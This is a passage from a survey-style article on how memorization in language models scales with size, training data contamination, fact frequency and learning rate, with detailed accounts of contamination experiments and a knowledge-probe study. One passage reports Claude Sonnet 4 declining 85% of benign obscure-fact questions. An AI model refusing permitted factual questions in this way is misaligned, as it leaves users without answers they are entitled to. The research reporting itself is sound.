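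The slope also depended heavily on the choice of passages. For the main result, Carlini and colleagues deliberately picked many passages that are repeated in the Pile, some of them hundreds of times. When they instead drew 1,000-token passages at random and gave the models the first 950 tokens, the largest model completed 7% of the passages and the smallest 4%, a gain of 3 points over a 48-fold increase in size, or less than 2 points per tenfold increase. The same models can therefore produce a steep curve or a nearly flat one on text from the same corpus, which is a problem for using steepness as the mark of memorization.

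Tirumala and colleagues (2022) and Biderman and colleagues (2023) also found that larger models memorize more. More recent results are mostly consistent with this, but they also show that several other factors matter at least as much as size.

### Differences between model families

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) ran a shorter version of the test, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, on 20 models from six families whose training data are public. Within a family, recall rose with model size in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. In the OLMo 2 family, for example, the 1-billion-parameter model completed 39,219 of the sampled passages and the 32-billion-parameter model completed 96,284, about two and a half times as many.

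Recall rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained only on code, completed nearly 10% of its passages. OLMo 3 completed a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training corpus. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller fraction of the Pile passages than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had used only part of the Pile and had removed duplicates first. A plot that pooled these two families could easily show recall falling with size.

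Chen and colleagues' score counts any correct continuation, so it includes passages a model could have predicted without having seen them. This may matter more for larger models. Ordinary prose made up 5.5% of the passages that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model completed and 8.6% of those that the 12-billion-parameter model completed. Code and other rigidly structured text still made up about three quarters of the total. The researchers suggest that a better grasp of language helps larger models memorize prose, but it could also help them predict prose they haven't seen.

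### The learning rate can reverse the trend

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers often set it lower for larger models, which otherwise tend to become unstable. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a comparison between model sizes.

They fine-tuned Pythia models, training them further on a small set of student essays containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. They then measured how well a model's probabilities separated these details in its training essays from those in essays it was not trained on, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). One of their four scores compares each model with a second model of the same size, trained in the same way on the other half of the essays. The second model is a tighter control than GPT-2 because it was trained on the same kind of text, but not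 on the same essays.

Researchers trained smaller models at a learning rate of 0.0001 and their largest, with 1 billion parameters, at 0.00001. The largest model appeared to memorize less than the 70-million-parameter model because its learning rate was lower. When they trained every size at the same rate, the largest model memorized the most at all three rates they tried. Higher rates usually led to more memorization, even among runs that reached the same training loss, and the researchers could not explain why.

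Using one rate for every size isn't necessarily fair either, because it can keep the largest models from converging, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. It is safer to train each size at several rates, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did, and check whether the ordering stays the same.

The researchers stopped each run when its loss on held-out text was lowest. At that point, the 160-million-parameter model had usually memorized less than the 70-million-parameter one, because it reached its lowest loss within one or two passes through the essays. Across their datasets, they found no consistent effect of model size under this stopping rule. But larger models did memorize more of a set of medical cases when training continued well past the point of lowest loss.

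Another of their experiments bears on whether models recall answers or apply rules. The models had to produce an applicant's identification number, which could be calculated from details in the applicant's file using a rule that the file never stated. The researchers varied the rule's difficulty and kept the files the same. Models of all three sizes learned the easiest rule and memorized almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized numbers instead, especially with long training. Averaged over the five rules, memorization was about equal at all three sizes, so a model's size would have been little help in telling whether it was calculating a number or recalling it.

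### Putting a test into the training data

Recalling a test's answers can directly inflate a model's score. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test questions or answers, and they can study it by deliberately training models on such data.

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

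With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models, but they jumped at around 100 copies. Scores also rose with model size, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

This happened even though the copies were more diluted in the larger models' training data. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies come to 140 million tokens. That is about a fifth of the 680 million tokens that the smallest model trained on, but only 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion. Dilution reduces the benefit of the copies, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they trained contaminated models for longer on fresh text.

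Larger models gained more from copies of the test in their training data, but that gain shrank sooner as they trained on more fresh text. At 34 million parameters, more fresh text kept lowering the loss on the test unless the data contained about 32 copies or more. At 93 million, more fresh text raised the loss even with one copy.

### Rephrased and perturbed questions

To check whether the models had learned any mathematics from the copies, Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased problems without changing the numbers. They also perturbed problems by changing the numbers but not the structure, so that the memorized answer was wrong. For example, if the original problem is to find the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 7, the answer is 2. A rephrased version might begin "Divide 2^10 by 7" and have the same answer. A perturbed version could use 2^11, which changes the answer to 4.

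The gain vanished when the problems were rephrased or perturbed. At every model size and number of copies, models solved at most 0.04% of the rephrased problems (2 out of 5,000) and none of the perturbed ones. The researchers conclude that the gains came from memorization, not generalization.

A model that solves a problem in its original wording but fails when the wording changes was relying on the exact text, which explains the high scores. But the result can't show that the models learned nothing general from the copies, because models trained on no copies also scored 0.04% and 0%. This is a floor effect: competition mathematics is far too hard for models this small, so they would still have scored about zero even if contamination had made them somewhat better at algebra.

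Loss is more sensitive than accuracy here. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on perturbed test problems fell in 14 of 17 cases, by as much as 2.8. Comparing the loss of clean and contaminated models on the perturbed problems before any fine-tuning would be a fairer test of whether the contaminated models had learned anything from the copies of the test problems.

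### The falling loss floor

The same team fitted a scaling law to the loss on the original test solutions, with separate constants for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R)/C^α(R)

C is the computation spent on training, approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. E(R), like L₀ in the earlier formula, is the loss that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies, which means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rose from 2.7% to 96.6%.

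Almost every model with even one copy of the test in its training data reached a loss below 3.594. If the fitted curve held indefinitely, an uncontaminated model could not reach that level with any amount of computation on clean text. Whether text is predictable therefore depends on what a model has trained on, and two model series trained on different leaked test material can have quite different size curves on the same test.

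The figure of 3.594 is extrapolated from five very small models, so it shouldn't be taken as a real limit. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit put the floor for general text at 1.82. Although the two numbers come from different texts and tokenizers, a large model trained on clean data would very likely reach a loss below 3.594 on mathematical solutions.

Memorized solutions also fail more often when tokens are sampled more randomly, even if the questions are unchanged. At a sampling temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions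 of 400. Longer solutions give the model more chances to pick a wrong token, and a model that can't do the mathematics can only reach the answer by recalling it.

### Hubble: unseen questions from the same tests

Larger models can answer some test questions without having seen them, which avoids the floor effect. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such models for *HUBBLE*, a suite for studying memorization. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each has a standard version and a version with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into its training text. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

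The standard model, which is the same size and was trained on the same corpus without the insertions, provides the control that the GPT-2 analysis could only approximate. The items with 0 copies are a second control, because they were left out at random.

The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion one at the same number of copies, and it showed memorization after fewer copies. The standard 8-billion model already did better on the tests, but that lead did not account for the whole difference. The training text and learning rate could not explain the rest, because they were the same for both sizes.

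At a given number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. This complicates the usual confound, in which larger models train on more text and so are exposed to each fact more often. A test that leaked a fixed number of times makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus, and this dilution reduces how much of the test the larger models memorize.

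The contaminated models mostly did no better than the standard ones on questions that Wei and colleagues had left out. They made small gains on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and on some versions of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. They did worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

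A floor effect can't explain this, because the standard 8-billion-parameter models got 66% to 72% of WinoGrande right, where guessing would get 50%, so their scores could have risen or fallen. The finding is therefore better evidence than the MATH experiment that models can memorize test questions without getting better at the task. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test questions isn't enough to learn the task from.

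WinoGrande also comes with perturbed items, because its questions are in pairs that differ by a few words, and the change reverses the answer. For example, a pair might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "big". The researchers inserted at most one sentence from each pair into the training data. Contaminated models did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on sentences unrelated to the training data, presumably because they gave the memorized answer where it no longer applied.

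Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answered the original questions no better than chance. But those models had trained on 100 billion tokens, and the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored only 28% on MMLU after that much training. Guessing would get 25%, so this is again close to a floor effect.

On ELLie, a test about sentences with missing words, the standard models got almost none of the items right. The contaminated models, which had test items inserted into their training data, got more than half right even on items that had not been inserted. However, many of these items shared a first sentence with inserted ones, so they had partly leaked, and the scores are not clear evidence of strong generalization.

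With the biographies, however, models trained on many rewordings could still supply the personal details. When each biography appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings recalled the details better from the person's name alone than the one trained on identical copies. So a model can memorize a fact without depending on particular wording, and passing a rephrased test doesn't show that it worked out the answer. Perturbed questions are the stronger check because a memorized answer to the original question doesn't help.

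### Whether the gap grows with size

If altered questions are about as hard as the originals, a model's drop in accuracy on them gives some idea of how much it relied on memory. The evidence is mixed on whether this drop grows or shrinks with model size.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GSMPlus, a set of altered versions of the same problems. They trained two copies of each model on a further 25 billion tokens, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. For the contaminated copy, the first 2 billion tokens included the GSM8K test questions five times. Their measure is the contaminated model's advantage over the clean one on GSM8K, minus its advantage on GSMPlus.

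By the end of this training, the advantage on GSM8K had nearly disappeared. It came back when the researchers trained the models on GSM8K's practice problems, which didn't include the test. When the last stage of training was fine-tuning on worked solutions, the part of the advantage that didn't carry over to GSMPlus was larger in the larger models. When the last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and gets rewarded for correct answers, that part was smaller in the larger models and sometimes negative, even though the leak was the same.

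The evidence for these two trends is weak. The advantages on GSM8K were mostly 2 to 4 points, and with about 1,300 questions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on such a difference is about 4 points. Each family also had only two model sizes. The results are a reason to doubt a single general trend, but they don't establish either of the two trends.

The best-known evidence for large released models comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It used 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. When asked to pick out the one new problem among five, people succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

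Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, but Mistral Large didn't, and neither did the leading models from other developers. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if they had memorized some of it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data only for its largest model. They think it more likely that strong models can solve the new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

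That explanation has an awkward consequence for the gap as a measure. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the original answers and solves a share g of fresh problems, and that what it memorized has nothing to do with what it can solve. Then its accuracy on the originals is m + (1 − m)g, and

gap = m(1 − g)

Memory only helps on problems that the model would otherwise get wrong. As g approaches 100%, the gap goes to zero however much the model has memorized. Here is an invented series in which memorization rises with size throughout:

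| Model | Memorized (m) | Fresh problems solved (g) | Originals solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |
| Medium | 15% | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |
| Large | 30% | 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

The gap grows and then shrinks, even though the large model has memorized six times as much as the small one. This could explain why larger models gained more in the contamination experiments on small models, yet the strongest released models show no gap.

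The formula also implies that the gap is a poor measure of memorization in strong models. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the fresh problems and solved just over half of them, which implies that it had memorized at least 12% of the originals. A model that solves 95% of fresh problems and has memorized 10% of the originals would have a gap of only half a point, well within the margin of error of about 1.7 points for sets of about 1,200 questions each. Several models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about memorization in current models.

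MATH has a public training split, which many developers use, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave out. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made simple alterations to problems from both and reports that most models did slightly worse, with the drop coming mainly from the training split. On the test split, most models did about as well on altered problems as on the originals. This difference suggests that exposure to the original problems caused the drop, and the inference doesn't require any assumption about model size.

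Many other studies alter questions without specifically testing for memorization. *FLUKE* (2025) made eleven kinds of change to arithmetic problems, such as misspellings, different punctuation and added negation, and measured how much each one disturbed three Llama 3.1 models. The average disturbance was 10.4% at 8 billion parameters, 3.8% at 70 billion and 5.4% at 405 billion. Negation remained hard at every size, with disturbances of 22%, 17% and 18%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) likewise found that stronger models coped with changes that badly hurt the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) found no clear effect of size, contrary to its expectation that larger models would hold up better. A misspelling can make a model fail on a problem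 that wasn't in its training data, so these results mostly measure brittleness, and an improvement with size needn't mean less memorization.

Plotting accuracy on the perturbed questions would be more useful. A rising curve on the original questions has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so it hardly helps tell memorization from learning. If models merely memorized the originals, larger ones should do no better on perturbed versions and might do worse, as with the WinoGrande pairs. If the probability of a rise is 0.1 in that case, to allow for perturbed questions that are also in the training data, and 0.9 if the models have learned the method, the likelihood ratio is 9. A rise would then turn even odds into a 90% probability that they learned the method. The test has to be easy enough that the models don't all score zero, and a rise wouldn't rule out memorization of the originals, since a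 model can do both, as Phi-2 apparently did.

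## Rare facts about the real world

Perturbing a question helps tell memorization from learned structure only if the same method can answer both versions. No method produces the founding year of a small town, and asking about a different town asks for a different fact. Researchers study how models answer such questions by measuring how recall depends on model size and on how often the training text mentions the fact.

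Researchers first studied how a fact's frequency in the training data affects recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on factual questions depended strongly on how many training documents mentioned the person or thing in question. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models answered reliably from memory only about popular subjects and needed to look up the rest. Most of what there is to know belongs to what researchers call the long tail, the many facts that each appear only a few times in the training data.

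Version (b) of the inference, that a strong dependence on size indicates stored facts, is most plausible for rare facts about the real world. If a model has to store these facts, and storage takes parameters, larger models should recall more of them, and newer models should recall no more than older ones of the same size. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised) is the most developed form of this argument.

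### Li's 1,400 questions

Li's test has seven tiers of 200 questions, from common knowledge to the very obscure. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth includes one about the year in which Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh includes one about the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). About 40% of the questions come from Wikidata and a quarter are about individual computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote most of the others. Li removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on years.

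A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Li tested 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N, with N in billions

The line gives an accuracy of 40% at 10 billion parameters, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at a trillion. Its R² is 0.910, so it accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the models. The sizes span a factor of 12,000, and a range that wide makes any trend stand out from the scatter. Models of the same size can still score very differently. Qwen3-Next and Hunyuan-A13B both have 80 billion parameters, but they scored 56% and 33%.

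Those two are mixture-of-experts models. Among the 41 such models in the sample, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. The storage argument implies this, because parameters that are inactive for the current token can still hold parts of facts.

The gap between 0.67 and 0.41 exaggerates the difference, though. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the first version of Li's analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and point out that the active parameter counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. When Li used each measure to estimate the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment with invented biographies is firmer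 evidence that the total matters rather than the active count.

### Why the curve is a straight line

Two simple assumptions imply that accuracy rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in model size.

Rank all the facts in the training text by frequency, with the most common at rank 1. The first assumption is that a model with N parameters recalls every fact down to some rank K and none beyond it, and that K grows as a power of N, so K = cN^g. The second is that the questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of rank, from k₁ to k₂. There are then as many questions about ranks 1,000 to 10,000 as about ranks 10,000 to 100,000. The model's accuracy is the share of this logarithmic range that it covers:

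accuracy = log₁₀(K/k₁) / log₁₀(k₂/k₁) = [g · log₁₀ N + log₁₀(c/k₁)] / log₁₀(k₂/k₁)

This is linear in log N as long as K lies between k₁ and k₂. Each tenfold increase in size adds g/log₁₀(k₂/k₁). If g is 1 and the questions run from rank 1,000 to rank 1 billion, the gain is one sixth, or 16.7 points, close to Li's 15.9.

We can get the power of N in more than one way. If every fact takes the same number of bits and the model stores the most common facts first, K is proportional to N and g is 1. This is roughly what happened with the random bit sequences in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, some of which were much more common than others.

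Smith, Shock and colleagues get a smaller power in *Predictable Confabulations*. They assume that a model has to represent more facts than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the representations overlap and recalling one fact brings up noise from the others. With n dimensions, the noise is about 1/√n. In the simplest case the strength of a fact's signal is proportional to its frequency, which falls with rank as k^(−z). The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise:

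k^(−z) > n^(−1/2), and so k < n^(1/(2z))

They estimated z at 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. If n grows in proportion to N, then g is 1/(2 × 1.23), or 0.41, and a model ten times as large recalls only 2.6 times as many facts. Both accounts lead to a straight line, so we can't use the line to decide which is right.

The choice of questions has a much larger effect on the curve. A model that recalls the million most common facts out of a billion scores 50% on the test in the example, where questions are spread evenly over log rank from 1,000 to 1 billion, but only 0.1% on a test that picks facts at random from the whole billion. On the second test, the curve would stay near zero for most of its length and then rise sharply, even though the models know the same facts.

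The derivation also works for ranked items other than facts. For example, rules ranked by how often the training text uses them would give the same line if larger models learned rules further down the list.

### How the sorting shapes the trend

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing strength, because most developers don't release the training text needed to rank the facts by frequency. Each question went into the tier of the weakest reference model that could answer it, or into the seventh tier if none could. When a stronger reference model failed a question that a weaker one had passed, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

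Dropping those questions removes evidence against a size trend, and the sorting does even more to produce one. By construction, the weakest reference model gets all of the first tier and none of the other six, which is one seventh of the test. The next gets two sevenths, and so on. Here are the five reference models with known sizes (the last three scores are with reasoning mode on):

| Reference model | Parameters | Score implied by the sorting | Measured score |
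|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |

The implied scores rise by 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The line fitted to all 93 models has a slope of 15.9. So the slope mostly results from Li's choice of reference models and from giving each tier equal weight. Anyone with enough mathematics problems could sort them with the same six models and get nearly the same scores for those models.

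Most of the other models fall near the line, which the sorting doesn't guarantee. Questions that are too obscure for a small Qwen model tend to be too obscure for small models from other developers. So the questions have a common order of difficulty, though mathematics problems might have one too. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI that Li didn't sort, adds some support. Scores on it have an R² of 0.90 with log size, though for only ten models.

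The slope also depends on how wrong answers are marked. Li's revised version gives them no marks. Deducting a full mark for each one raises the slope on the same responses from 15.9 to 29.5 points per tenfold increase in model size, because small models guess more. If tier scores also can't fall below zero, the slope is 16.5. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the first version used this floor, although the paper stated that it didn't. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name.

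These choices matter a great deal when performance is used to infer model size, as Li does for models whose sizes developers keep secret. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. In reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

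Refusals also complicate size estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. On the fitted line, a 22-point drop corresponds to a model less than a twentieth of the size. Li thinks the newer model probably still knows most of the answers but is more cautious about giving them, which is plausible but hard to check from the outside.

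Guessing raises scores, just as refusing to answer lowers them. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, got 18% on the seventh tier, and GPT-5.5 got 20%. The small model is very unlikely to have learned nearly as many extremely obscure facts as GPT-5.5. Half of the questions in that tier are about computer scientists, and a model gets half a mark for naming the right research field, even if its answer gives no evidence that it can identify the person.

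### Rare facts and the Densing Law

The better part of Li's case concerns time. It starts from a claim about how quickly small models are catching up with large ones.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's test score, so a 2-billion-parameter model that scores like a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To estimate effective size, they trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how loss on the test answers depends on size and training data. They then fitted a curve from loss to test score, using larger released models as well. Inverting both formulas converts any model's score into its effective size.

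They applied this to 29 open models on five tests of exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached so far, ρ_max, grew exponentially:

ln ρ_max = 0.007t + constant, with t in days

It doubled about every 3.3 months (ln 2/0.007 = 99 days). For instance, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after the latter's release, with about a third of the parameters.

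Li reasons that models can learn skills more efficiently but can't compress arbitrary facts, so accuracy on rare facts shouldn't improve over time at a fixed model size. If effective size doubles every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, then log₁₀ of effective size rises by 0.301/3.5 = 0.086 a month. In the sample used for this test, accuracy rises by 0.149 for each unit of log₁₀ N, so the Densing Law would predict a gain of 0.0129 a month at a fixed size, which is 1.3 percentage points a month or about 15 a year.

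Li fitted accuracy to log size and release date for 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The gain at fixed size was 0.0013 a month (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), a tenth of the predicted gain. The same kind of fit on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gave a gain of about 2 points a month.

Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to overturn this result and couldn't. They adjusted for developer and for model family, excluded the reasoning variants, excluded the reference models, and scored with and without the floor. The time trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They do object to Li calling the result a falsification of the Densing Law, since nobody had proposed that the law applied to the recall of rare facts.

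The trend in scores at a fixed model size is a much better test of memorization versus learned structure than the trend across sizes. Larger models do better on both rare facts and science questions, but at a fixed size, only the science scores rose quickly. Still, there are reasons not to read too much into the flat trend for rare facts.

Li's data exclude improvement on rare facts at the pace of the Densing Law, but they don't exclude slower improvement. At the upper end of Li's interval, the effective size for rare facts would double about every 13 months. Li therefore goes too far in concluding that small recent models know no more than older ones of the same size.

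Another is that the two trends measure different things. Xiao and colleagues track the densest model at each date, while Li's fit describes the average model, which may improve more slowly. The predicted 1.3 points a month could therefore be too high. (The comparison with GPQA Diamond avoids this problem, because both fits describe averages.)

Density also measures more than learned structure. Xiao and colleagues compute effective size using a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training a newer model on 10 trillion raises its density even if the model is otherwise no better. The newer model's training text may also include some of the test questions.

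Finally, a flat average can hide changes that cancel out. More training text should help a model recall rare facts if it has room for them. More frequent refusals lower the score, and so might a training mix with more code and mathematics, given how much filler text reduced the recall of biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The models may therefore still have had room for more facts, even though the trend shows that three years of changes together did little for the recall of rare facts per parameter.

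This partly supports version (c), which De Brouwer and colleagues apply to biology. If scores on a test rise by 2 points a month at fixed model size across many developers, better storage of rare facts is unlikely to be the main cause. A comparison between two particular models is much weaker evidence, as the 23-point gap between the two 80-billion-parameter models shows.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

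Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a wrong answer often doesn't mean the fact is missing, although Li's argument assumes it does.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways. To see whether a model had stored the fact, they gave it the article text leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date with reasoning off. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and in the reverse direction, at which club Oasis played its first gig.

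GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Rare facts were only a few points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. With reasoning turned on, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The first measure may overstate what models know, since a hundred words of context can help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Developers also tend to favor Wikipedia in training. No model got more than 28% of Li's seventh tier right, so today's models certainly have not stored some rarer facts, or can't reach them by any means tried so far.

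*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a similar effect of reasoning on rare facts for which sources support more than one answer. With reasoning turned on, the share of questions for which the model gave all the verified answers rose by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning sometimes made an answer worse, when the model settled on one account as the consensus and left out the other.

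In Li's data, reasoning added only 2.3 points on average over 30 pairs, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 60% to 77% with the same 1.6 trillion parameters. On the fitted line, that gain corresponds to a twelvefold increase in size.

This is a problem for version (c) even on a purely factual test. A newer model that reasons before it answers may beat an older model of the same size just because it is better at retrieving the facts it has stored, without having stored more facts or learned more structure in the subject.

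### Size and frequency together

Li's results don't support the converse of version (b), that anything requiring a large model must be a stored fact. Even the tier that depends most on size gains only 30 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That is less than half the gain in GPT-3's three-digit addition, which probably didn't rely on recitation.

A better sign of stored facts is a joint dependence on size and on the frequency of the particular fact. Smith and colleagues measured both. They asked 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the references with library databases, and another model judged their relevance. Each reference received a score for how accurate and relevant it was. (Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four researchers ran its validation.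 In 301 human ratings, it never passed an invented reference as real.)

To estimate how often a topic appears in training text, they counted the works about it in OpenAlex. The counts ran from about 1.2 million for climate change down to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. The scores fitted this formula:

score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ N + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here N is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A 70-billion-parameter model should score 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on one with a thousand. A 405-billion-parameter model should score 0.51 on the rarer topic, nearly as high as the smaller model on the common one. Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted score about as much as doubling the parameter count.

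Model size alone explained 42% of the variance in scores, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60%. Within single model families, *Predictable Confabulations* reports 74% to 94%, which suggests that differences in training between developers account for much of the rest. However, two of the four families had only three models each, and a line often fits three points well.

Larger models also correctly recalled less-cited papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in size. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

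We would expect this pattern if models store the most common facts first and larger models also store rarer ones. We would expect it less if they apply a general method. For example, a model that has learned to add should do about as well on a rare pair of numbers as on a common one. Once models can add reliably, larger ones should not learn additional sums in order of how often people write them down.

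Li's questions provide a closer test, because they include different facts about the same kinds of entity. For obscure institutions and places, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26%. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Prominence helped much more with names than with years, which Li attributes to thousands of documents naming a famous bridge while few mention the year it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of journals, and worse on those of towns, than Li expected from their prominence. These differences are easier to explain if a model needs enough mentions of each fact than if it relies on general familiarity with the subject.

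The evidence from frequency has weaknesses. The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often any one fact appears. A larger number also makes the task easier in another way, since a model asked for ten papers on climate change has over a million to choose from. Smith and colleagues couldn't vary frequency, and they call for experiments that do. Wei and colleagues' Hubble experiment comes close because it assigned the number of copies at random, and the larger model in that experiment needed fewer copies.

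Suppose that accuracy on some test rises with model size and, at every size, is lower for rarer items. The probability of this pattern is perhaps 0.95 if the answers are stored facts and perhaps 0.3 if they come from a general method, since models also do somewhat better on sums with common numbers. These rough guesses give a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of stored facts, which raises their probability from 50% to 76%. The rise with size alone would have raised it to 51%. The test must measure the rarity of the item, not of the kind of problem, because a rule that seldom appears in the training text may also need a large model to learn it.

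## Learnable rules of different frequency and difficulty

Larger models sometimes learn rules that smaller models miss. Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They started with a problem simple enough that they could calculate in advance what a network of any size should learn.

### Features compete for room

They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. In each task, the network received a list of random numbers and had to compute certain weighted sums of them. Every batch contained fresh random inputs, so the networks had no repeated examples to memorize, and any improvement with model size had to come from learned structure.

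Each task depends on its own features, which are particular combinations of the input numbers. A feature's weight is the extra error that a network makes on the task if it lacks that feature. The network has to squeeze its input into N numbers, where N is its width, so it can keep at most N features across all 32 tasks. If task k makes up a fraction π_k of the examples and its feature j has weight λ_kj, then leaving out that feature raises the average loss by

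u_kj = π_k · λ_kj

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. The average loss is the sum of the missing features' utilities, so the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

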